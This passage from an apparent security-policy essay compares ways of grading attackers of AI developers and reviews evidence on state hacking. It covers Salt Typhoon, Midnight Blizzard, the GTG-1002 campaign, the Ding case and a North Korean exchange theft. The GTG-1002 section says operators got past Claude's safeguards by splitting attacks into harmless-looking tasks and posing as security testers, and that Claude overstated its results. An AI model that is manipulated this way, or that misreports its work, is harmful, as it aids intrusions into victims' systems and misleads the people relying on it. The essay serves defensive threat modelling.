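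The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all use the term "well-resourced", but none of the phrases he quotes from them attaches a figure to it. The OC scale applies the same word to terrorist organisations at OC3, where the budget stops at $1 million. Google DeepMind's "well-resourced state actors" could be running an OC4 operation with $10 million or an OC5 operation with $1 billion. The term also doesn't specify which resource the attacker has, so it could describe a group with plenty of money and no laboratory or a university scientist with a laboratory and no money.

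This causes trouble when a developer tests a model. The testers must decide how much time and which tools to give the imitation attackers, and whether the model gets five attempts at a problem or a hundred. An attacker with money and patience can make a hundred attempts. A developer that allows five may honestly report that its model gives little help to a well-resourced attacker, while a competitor that allows a hundred finds the opposite for a similar model. Zhang expects the objection that companies have different threat models and should not have to share one. He answers that they can still disagree about which attackers matter, as long as they describe them in common terms, and this seems right.

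### Grading by six attributes

Zhang's own proposal splits the attacker into six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

- **Technical sophistication:** skill with AI models, from typing prompts (S1) to redefining what is possible (S5).
- **Domain knowledge:** expertise in the harmful subject before using any AI, from uninformed (P1) to authoritative (P5).
- **Organisation:** from a lone actor or a cluster of up to four people (C1) to an institution of a hundred or more (C5).
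- **Infrastructure:** from what anyone can obtain (I1) to large, permanent facilities (I4).
- **Money:** from under $1,000 (F1) to over $10 million (F5).
- **Time horizon:** from under a day (T1) to over six months (T5).

Some of the tiers are based on evidence. For money, he used a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $900,000 in today's dollars. The evidence on time is weaker because it combines how long terrorists spent planning with how long hackers stayed inside a network before being found, which are different phases of an attack. He acknowledges this and treats both as rough guides. The top tiers are also coarse. An OC4 operation with 100 people and a year, and an OC5 operation with 1,000 people and several years, can both be C5 and T5.

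The OC scale grades the ability to steal a model, while Zhang's attributes mainly grade the ability to do harm with one, particularly one that anybody can download. A threat model for stolen weights needs both, and the people most able to steal a model may not be those most able to do harm with it. Google DeepMind, in a policy Zhang quotes, argues that the actors who would gain most help with mass-casualty weapons are unlikely to match OC3 groups' ability to steal a model. This is reassuring only if those actors would have to steal the model themselves.

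### One grade or six

Two invented groups show what each method misses. The first is three security researchers, each with ten years' experience, who have $900 in total and work on their own laptops for five months. The second is a sect of sixty people under one leader. It has $20 million, an ordinary office and years to spend, but none of its members knows anything about computing or security.

On the OC scale, the researchers are stronger than OC2's single professional with a few weeks, so they belong at the lower end of OC3, although they have an amateur's budget. OC3 has a score of 4 for finding an undiscovered software flaw, which is plausible for them, and the same score for bribery, which is implausible because they could offer an engineer very little.

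The sect is harder to place. Its budget is above the OC4 ceiling, but the scale counts people with relevant experience, and the sect has none. An analyst who grades its present skills will choose OC1, where bribery scores 1, while one who considers what $20 million could buy, including hired hackers, will choose OC3 or higher, where bribery scores 4. The second grade is better supported, but both are defensible. RAND suggests choosing the level that fits best, then adjusting for how the particular attacker differs from it.

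The six attributes show the difference directly:

| Attribute | Three researchers | Rich sect |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S3: builds tools around AI models | S1: types prompts |
| Domain knowledge (hacking) | P4: works and solves problems independently | P1: none |
| Organisation | C1: small cluster | C4: thirty to a hundred people under central command |
| Infrastructure | I1: publicly available | I1: publicly available |
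| Money | F1: under $1,000 | F5: over $10 million |
| Time horizon | T4: one to six months | T5: over six months |

A developer worried about the researchers would look first at its software, while one worried about the sect would look first at its own staff and contractors. The table also shows that the sect's weakness may not last, because money can buy skill, and some of that skill could come from AI. Zhang cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when the user spends more on running them.

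Six separate attributes do not show the developer which group is more dangerous. The tier numbers add up to 14 for the researchers and 17 for the sect, but there is no reason to think that a tier of money is worth the same as a tier of knowledge. Zhang says that the combination is what matters but gives no rule for ranking the 12,500 possible combinations. Nobody could recommend defences for each of them, whereas the OC scale has only five levels and RAND has matched each to a level of security.

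More attributes also give an analyst more chances to make mistakes. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a criminal group that rents its infrastructure. He grades that infrastructure I3, although he defines I3 as infrastructure the attacker owns and controls. He also grades the group's skill with AI S3 but describes it as intermediate, which is his name for S2. These mistakes are small, but Zhang designed the system, and analysts with less practice will probably make more of them.

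For most threat models it makes sense to fill in the attributes first, since they show which of the 38 routes are realistic for a particular group. The OC level can then serve as a summary for people who set budgets, with a note wherever it fits badly. The researchers would be OC3 without the bribery. The sect would be OC1 for anything it has to do itself and OC3 or above for anything it can pay others to do.

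## The evidence on great-power rivals

China and Russia have a long public record of cyber operations, but very little of it concerns AI companies. Writers on AI security often merge the claims that these states can break into a frontier developer, that they want to, and that they have already done so. Break-ins at telephone companies and into officials' email accounts are evidence of ability, and the choice of targets is evidence of intent. Only a confirmed theft would show that either state has taken a frontier model.

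### Salt Typhoon, Volt Typhoon and Microsoft's email

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for Chinese hackers who got into telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they collected call records, the live calls of selected people, and information from the systems that carriers use for court-ordered surveillance. The break-ins became public in autumn 2024. TechRadar reported in *US Government says Salt Typhoon still lurks on telecoms networks* that CISA believed some of the hackers were still inside months after the carriers had spotted them.

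In August 2025 CISA (2025), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from several allied countries blamed hackers sponsored by the Chinese government for the Salt Typhoon campaign. The FBI counted more than 200 American companies among the targets, and the campaign reached 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). The agencies traced the operations back to at least 2021, about three years before the public heard of them. NSA (2025) linked the activity to several Chinese companies. The Treasury Department had already sanctioned one of them, Sichuan Juxinhe, in January 2025 for direct involvement in Salt Typhoon, according to a statement in Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*. Chinese officials call the allegations disinformation.

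AI companies do not appear in these official accounts, but their engineers use the same telephone networks, and developers cannot control the carriers' security. RAND's experts scored eavesdropping at 4 out of 5 for the standard operations of leading states, and Salt Typhoon supports that score.

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, is better known for keeping its access to systems than for stealing from them. In May 2023 Microsoft reported finding it in infrastructure organisations in the United States and Guam, which has large American military bases. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the hackers had kept a foothold in some victims' systems for at least five years. The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water services, and many had little value for spying, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis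 or war. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the machines, so security software had little to detect. Beijing denies involvement, and a Chinese government agency blamed a ransomware gang.

An intruder as patient as Volt Typhoon, which stayed hidden for five years, could wait inside an AI developer for a better model to steal, or for the moment when sabotage would do the most damage. A group that broke into a developer in 2023 and hid equally well might still be there.

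The main Russian example is the intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023 the group tried common passwords on many accounts and got into an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, then used it to reach the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and said the hackers had first looked for what it knew about them. In March it added that they were using what they had found to try to reach its source code and internal systems.

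Microsoft was then running the data centres used to train and serve OpenAI's models. Nobody has reported that the hackers got into them, but the episode shows how a state could target a developer through a supplier.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude, the company's AI model, to break into other organisations. Anthropic, which named the group GTG-1002, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and warning victims. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

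Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of breaches, though some news reports described 30. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* put the number at no more than four, or about one target in eight. The group did not breach the US government, and Anthropic would not say whether the group had tried to breach any part of it.

The operators built a framework around Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that divided each attack into small technical jobs. Each job looked harmless on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. In one stage that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

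Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That figure appears to cover running the attacks but not building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. People also had to approve the move to an active attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. They had good reason to check, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Klein thought the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI.

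Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours alone would be weak evidence, since they fit a private contractor as well as a government office, but Klein said he had other evidence he could not disclose. MITRE's entry on the campaign used the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the charge "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025).

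Outside critics objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out. Its report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all already available and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the attack, but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer, according to the AI Incident Database. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research labs it had agreements with.

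Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt. She found it odd that a Chinese state group chose Claude when it could run a private model that no American company monitors, and she suggested that the group wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work and the operators expected to lose some accounts. No public evidence supports either explanation.

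These criticisms weaken the attribution and the claim of novelty more than the basic account. Anthropic held the logs, so it was well placed to count targets and requests, though nobody else has been able to check its figures. It had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful, and the report recommends using AI for defence. But it also admitted, against that interest, that attackers had talked their way past the model's safeguards for long enough to break into several organisations.

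Later cases make the basic account easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The group prepared or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the code until it went undetected.

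In December 2026 The New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were suspected of using Artex, an AI hacking tool, to break into American government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denied it. The evidence so far is weaker than the headlines suggest. The FBI had warned about Artex on 13 November without linking it to these breaches or to China, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Microsoft had seen a China-aligned group use the tool against hundreds of organisations, but that does not establish that the same group entered the government systems. Artex is also open source, so its use does little to identify the attacker.

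### The Google case and other attempts on AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company was committed by an employee and involved no hacking. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights.

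While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. At one point an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was pitching in China, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, about nineteen months after the first uploads and less than two weeks before he resigned.

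In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts.

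Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he offered to help bring China's computing power up to the international level. They also argued he meant to help two state-controlled bodies. His lawyers said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

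In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft, a finding that requires less proof than a criminal conviction. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

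A threat model does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an analyst can still treat the case as a sign that Chinese policy rewards people who bring such knowledge home. But it is poor evidence that Chinese intelligence recruits engineers at AI companies, and the January verdict can no longer be cited as proof of state espionage.

There are few reports of hackers targeting AI companies directly. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected Chinese group had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent its employees emails with malicious attachments, which its defences had blocked. Three months earlier, The New York Times had reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

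The most determined publicly known attempt to reach an unreleased model came from criminals. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking gang that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in 2026 and tried, but failed, to get access to an unreleased version of Claude.

### The public record of stolen weights

No government or company has publicly reported that a state stole a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, of a leak of one of the most capable models of its time. The clear case is Meta's first LLaMA model, which somebody posted online about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers in early 2023. The arguable one is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the company had already given outsiders the file, and nobody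 has blamed a state.

How much this silence proves depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that some state has stolen a frontier model at 20%, and thinks such a theft would have had a 30% chance of becoming public by now. The silence should lower the estimate only to about 15%. For theft by an activist who would publish the file, the chance of it becoming public might be 95%, and the same silence would lower a 20% estimate to about 1%. The public record is therefore good evidence that activists have not stolen the leading closed models, but weak evidence that intelligence services have not.

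The 30% is a guess, but several facts suggest it should not be high. A state would have good reason to hide the theft, the victim might never notice it, and a company that did notice could have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon both went unnoticed for years. Still, the silence is not a sign of theft, because we would also see it if no state had ever tried.

Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to distil American models, which they would have less need to do if their government had given them the weights. This is weak evidence that the government has not stolen the weights, because it might have stolen them without sharing them.

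### Grading the three claims

| Claim | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| It can break into a frontier developer | Strong, but inferred from other targets | Strong, but inferred from other targets |
| It wants what frontier developers have | Strong for know-how and outputs, moderate for weights | Weak for frontier models, stronger for military AI |
| It has stolen a frontier model's weights | No public evidence | No public evidence |

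The evidence that rivals are capable comes from the intrusions described above and from what is known about the developers' defences. Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI companies, and Midnight Blizzard still read its executives' email. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. A company at that level should be able to stop a criminal syndicate but not a leading state. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, so they may miss defences that the company keeps private. Anthropic also accepted that it needs to spend more on protection against advanced states.

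China's interest in American AI is well documented, though much of the evidence concerns companies and individuals such as Ding. The security company CrowdStrike judged in June 2026 that China-affiliated hackers had posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year. US intelligence agencies also rank China as the most active cyber threat to American networks. Neither finding is specifically about model weights. The claim that China's government wants them is a reasonable inference from how useful they would be.

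The evidence on Russia suggests an interest in AI that would help it in the war in Ukraine. Anthropic found that the group GTG-20006 stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The group seemed particularly interested in AI for military drones, which a Russian factory could use immediately. A frontier language model would also be valuable to Russia, which has no comparable model of its own, but no public case shows its intelligence services trying to steal one.

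### Where these groups fall on the OC scale

RAND's scale grades operations, so the same state appears at several levels. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon fit OC4, the level for a state's standard operations, because they took years of work and, in the telecoms intrusions, specialised knowledge of the equipment. The Microsoft intrusion began with a technique available to OC1 actors, but its later stages and state backing put it at OC3 or OC4. GTG-1002 looks like OC3, since Klein compared its work to that of about ten people and it mostly used public tools. Ding is also OC3 because he was an insider.

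AI is making these grades less dependable. Anthropic also described GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates in Hunan province. Claude did much of the research, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. An analyst using RAND's table would expect that output from a much larger team. The group's interests matched those of the Chinese state, but most of the victims it attacked by hand were inside China, so its relationship with the government is unclear.

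None of these operations clearly reached OC5, the level for a leading state's highest priorities. OC5 operations are the least likely to become public, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that they are rare. The view that China and Russia can mount them is an inference from their budgets and from what officials with access to secret evidence have told RAND.

A developer would not necessarily face an OC5 operation, however. Even a leading state can run only a handful a year, and it also has to spy on weapons programmes and foreign leaders and, in Russia's case, support a war. A model that is a few months behind the best available would probably attract an OC4 operation at most. An unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research would be a much higher priority for a state's best people, and the developer may not know when its model has become that important to a state.

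## The evidence on North Korea and Iran

North Korea's hackers mostly steal cryptocurrency, which leaves a public trail that outside companies can trace to estimate how much was taken. The evidence on them is therefore unusually good, though nearly all of it concerns money. Iran's cyber operations tend to follow its conflicts with Israel and the United States, and their results are much harder to measure. No public case shows either country stealing a frontier model, so analysts have to infer what they could do to an AI developer from their attacks on other targets.

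### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, but the break-in took months. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarises Binance's report on the break-in.

In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the hackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer through a real job site. After a live video interview and a second round with a fake chief executive,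 the engineer downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. Malware in the test gave the hackers control of the machine.

On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two more engineers, one of whom was the June target. His computer held a token for running new software on Binance's servers. Nine days later the hackers used this access to reach the service that signs Binance's transactions. Binance found no sign that its private keys had leaked. The hackers did not need the keys, because the service signed their transfers.

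TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the hackers' preparations on the blockchain began only 36 hours before the theft (Sabin 2026, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*). By then the campaign was more than four months old, but anyone watching only the blockchain would have had no earlier warning.

The issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, can freeze them, and Binance counts about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted. The thieves still held about $3.28 billion in more than 950 wallets when Elliptic, another tracing company, examined the laundering. Even after the freezes, they had twice what they took in the previous record theft.

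The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October and named the group as TraderTraitor, its label for North Korean hackers who target cryptocurrency companies. TRM Labs and a third tracing company, Chainalysis, had already reached the same conclusion. Part of their evidence was that money from Binance had mixed at one address with money stolen from another exchange, Bitget, in September, according to CoinGape's *Binance Hack Update* (2026). Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* reported that TRM also saw similarities to an April theft, including small withdrawals from a mixing service to fund the operation and signatures collected in advance. However, the laundering looked different from that after earlier thefts.

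Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, denied the charge on 3 November and called it "a trite provocation", according to Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack and Criticizes FBI Probe* (2026). A pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan complained that the FBI had not explained how it knew who controlled the wallets. The complaint is partly fair. The mixed funds suggest that the same people robbed Bitget and Binance, but the link to Pyongyang depends on earlier attributions and unpublished intelligence. Still, the FBI and two companies with their own data agree, and the method matches a long series of thefts. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI named no individuals and that its use of one label does not prove that the same people carried out each theft.

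### Counting the thefts

The largest theft before Binance was $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The hackers got in through a developer's laptop at a company that supplied Bybit with software, according to Fortune (2026). The FBI (2024) and Japanese police jointly attributed the 2024 theft of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin to the same group. It began when a fake recruiter tricked an employee of another supplier into running a coding test. Bitget lost about $387 million in September 2026.

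Chainalysis and TRM Labs publish the most widely quoted totals for North Korea's crypto thefts, and the totals differ. Chainalysis put the thefts at $1.34 billion in 2024 and $2.02 billion in 2025, bringing its running total to $6.75 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto theft in 2025* (2025). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts $12.8 billion since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. That leaves about $5.4 billion through the end of 2025, about $1.35 billion less than Chainalysis's total.

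Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. According to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026), TRM said its figure for the first half of 2026 covered only hacks and exploits, not phishing, fraud or the earnings of covert remote workers. The two companies also have to decide which thefts to attribute to North Korea and how to price the coins. Mixing their figures causes mistakes. For example, Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, gave Reuters a minimum total of about $13.5 billion, which seems to be Chainalysis's figure plus the amounts for Bitget and Binance. It leaves out the $643 million that TRM counted in the first half of 2026.

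For a threat model, the distribution of thefts matters more than the total stolen, because a forecast based on a typical theft would miss most of the loss. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM's $12.8 billion total, and the other 95 average about $39 million each. Chainalysis found that the number of North Korean incidents fell by 74% in 2025 while the money stolen rose by 51%.

### Remote workers with false identities

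North Korea also has its people use stolen or invented identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, mostly in technology, and their salaries go to the government. Accomplices in the United States often keep the company laptops at home so that the workers appear to log in from there. The FBI warned on 13 October 2026 that the workers also steal sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*. Chainalysis attributes some of the largest thefts to workers who had gained privileged access inside cryptocurrency companies.

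AI has made the scheme easier. Applicants use it to write CVs and interview answers, solve coding tests, translate into natural English, and alter their faces, voices and backgrounds on video, according to OKdiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte* (2026). Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the security company Pindrop, told Axios that North Koreans submitted one in 343 job applications to its customers last year and one in 47 this year. Pindrop sells protection against such fraud, and its customers may attract more of it than other employers, so the increase is better evidence than the exact rates.

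The scheme threatens AI developers because it skips the hardest part of an attack, which is getting inside. The hackers who robbed Binance spent months learning who worked on its wallets and breaking into their computers. An employee has a staff directory, a company laptop and access to internal code on the first day. RAND's experts thought attackers below OC4 were unlikely to succeed by planting a job candidate, but they were judging single operations. North Korea can send thousands of applicants and needs only a few to succeed.

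Most of these workers probably want to keep drawing a salary, and one who maintains a billing system at a frontier developer should have no access to the model weights. The worker could still copy research notes or pass colleagues' names to a more skilled team. Suppliers and contractors may be easier to infiltrate, since they often hire remotely and check applicants less. An employer who discovers one of these workers should treat the case as a possible state intrusion, even if the worker appears only to have collected wages.

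### How the groups use AI

On 29 October 2026, the day of the Binance theft, Microsoft published an assessment of AI use by eight North Korean groups on a four-stage scale: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operational. It rated three groups operational, meaning that AI is part of their daily work, four accelerating and one expanding. One of the three operational groups is Jade Sleet, which the FBI calls TraderTraitor. As recently as March, a Microsoft analyst had said on the company's podcast that Jade Sleet was more bureaucratic and probably had less freedom to experiment with AI.

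The scale measures how routinely a group uses AI, not how much AI improves its results. The evidence behind it is mostly about speed. Between 8 and 12 June, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three invented companies in turn and approached people in cybersecurity, AI and recruitment, according to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA* (2026). Another group made more than 100 bait documents for South Korean targets in two months, dozens of them within a few minutes. Two groups have used the AI hacking tool Artex since late October. Microsoft says people still direct all these operations.

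AI seems to help the weaker hackers most. Infobae also describes HexagonalRodent, a group that the security company Expel linked to North Korea. In the first three months of 2026, its malware collected data from 2,726 developers' computers on 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets, which held up to $12 million. The hackers used ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor, and left their prompts where Expel could read them. Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, told Wired that few of the technology workers North Korea sends abroad are highly skilled, and that AI lets the rest run successful campaigns.

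The group at Microsoft's "expanding" stage is Emerald Sleet, better known as Kimsuky, which specialises in espionage. It reportedly runs open-weight models on its own computers, where no AI company can read its prompts or close its account. If so, Microsoft may have ranked it too low, because such use leaves fewer traces for outsiders to find. Developers' reports of banned accounts also miss it, and they will cover a shrinking share of what careful groups do.

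Researchers disagree about whether the Binance thieves used AI. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs said new techniques in the group's recent thefts suggested ample use of AI, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy thought AI might have led parts of the theft and the laundering. Elliptic disagreed after examining thousands of transfers, COINTURK reported in *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı*. When a transaction failed, the thieves' software often sent the same one again. An AI agent would probably have tried another route, so Elliptic thought the pattern looked more like scripts written and supervised by people. It could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen which services to use.

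Elliptic's argument about the laundering is stronger, because the speed that impressed other analysts shows only that the laundering was automated. Its evidence does not cover the break-in, and the thieves could have used AI to write the scripts. The only AI that certainly played a part was Binance's own internal tool, which the hackers turned against its engineers. AI developers use such tools more than almost anyone, and an intruder who took one over could use it to act on many employees' machines.

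### Iran's spies, saboteurs and false activists

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. During the fighting that followed, the Israeli security company Check Point reported that a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards was trying to steal passwords from Israeli cybersecurity experts and computer science professors. The hackers posed as assistants to technology executives or researchers. This is one of the few public signs that Iranian spies target the kind of people who work at AI companies, though the hackers' aim may have been military.

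Other spying had a direct military use. Amazon's security team later reported that a group working for Iran's intelligence ministry had gained access to live camera feeds from Jerusalem a few days before Iran fired missiles at the city. The damage in the United States was small, and on 30 June 2025 CISA, the FBI and the NSA said they had seen no coordinated campaign there that they could attribute to Iran.

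That changed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. In March a group calling itself Handala claimed a destructive attack on Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, and Stryker confirmed a worldwide disruption to its Microsoft systems. On 7 April the FBI, CISA, the NSA and other agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery, in critical infrastructure across the United States.

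Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian activist movement. The US Justice Department says it is a front for Iran's intelligence ministry, and in March 2026 the department seized websites that it said the ministry had run under Handala's and other names. CyberAv3ngers, which broke into controllers at American water utilities in 2023, also posed as an independent group, but the US government says it belongs to the Revolutionary Guards. Fronts let Iran frighten the public while denying responsibility, and they have reason to exaggerate the damage they do.

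State-backed groups that pose as activists can mislead a threat model. A developer that mistakes Handala for a few angry volunteers will underestimate its patience and its access to state intelligence, while one that believes everything Handala posts will overestimate its skill. The best approach is to judge the group by the damage that victims or independent investigators have confirmed.

Less is publicly known about Iran's use of AI than about North Korea's. *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects Iran to keep adding AI at every stage of its intrusions, but a forecast is weak evidence of what Iran can do now. Given Iran's record, a developer has more reason to worry about sabotage than about the theft of weights, especially if the American or Israeli military uses its models.

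### Whether headcount and budget predict results

North Korea has thousands of hackers, but TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, experts told Bloomberg. By headcount and time, the Binance operation fits OC3, the level for about ten professionals working for several months. TraderTraitor's members also have a state's protection, training from an early age, and colleagues in other units who can share tools and information. These advantages put the group on the border between OC3 and OC4. Even if the remote workers' skills would put them at OC1 or OC2, they count as OC3 once a company hires them, because they are insiders.

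Comparing North Korea's remote-worker scheme with TraderTraitor suggests that headcount predicts very little about how much money a group brings in. The scheme has thousands of operators, according to Microsoft, and earns salaries, while a dozen people in TraderTraitor took $6.36 billion in an evening. But the comparison is biased, because TraderTraitor is famous for being the most successful group, and many gangs of the same size steal very little and go unreported.

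RAND's scale was also never meant to predict the size of a loss. It rates OC3 groups as very likely to trick staff into giving access, so its users should not have been surprised by how the attackers got into Binance. The loss was so large because one signing service could release billions of dollars. The attackers' persistence also mattered. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reported that Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year. If the successful campaign was the 58th, the success rate was under 2%, but the attackers still stole an average of more than $100 million per attempt.

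Budget also predicts results poorly because money cannot quickly buy the specialists North Korea needs. The money its thieves kept from Binance would pay for three OC5 operations, but the government has other uses for it. United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be paying for about 40% of the country's weapons of mass destruction programmes.

Iran's recent operations mostly fit OC3 or below. Some of its attacks on industrial controllers relied on default passwords, which an amateur could try. But its best work suggests OC4. Iranian hackers spent about fourteen months inside the Albanian government's networks before launching a destructive attack in 2022. Neither Iran nor North Korea has publicly shown the physical operations or the access to telephone networks that make China and Russia so hard to keep out.

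### From stealing money to stealing weights

The first half of a TraderTraitor operation would work much the same way against an AI developer. The group targets engineers who install new tools and sometimes look for new jobs, and it has already approached people who work in AI. The next step would also partly work. At Binance, the hackers took over a system that was allowed to use the keys. The machines that run an AI model similarly have to be able to read its weights, so someone who can put new software on those machines may not need to break any encryption.

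The last step is different because a cryptocurrency transfer is a short message, while a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes. Copying it out in 20 minutes would need a connection of about 19 gigabits per second, and an ordinary office line of 100 megabits per second would take about two and a half days. TraderTraitor's thefts work partly because they finish before anyone can react. A developer that limits how much data can leave its most sensitive servers would remove that advantage, though a patient intruder could copy the file slowly. North Korea may not care whether the victim notices, since being blamed for years has not stopped it.

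The group also has little financial reason to switch targets. Banerjee guessed that a buyer might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, and the thieves kept about thirty times that from Binance after the freezes. They would have more reason to steal a model that would help them rob more exchanges, as an unreleased model that is very good at hacking could. Other North Korean units spy for the army and the weapons programmes and do not have to make a profit. The group's skill at theft is therefore good evidence that North Korea could get into an AI developer, weaker evidence that it could get the weights out, and very little evidence that it wants them.

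## The evidence on criminals, terrorists and lone attackers

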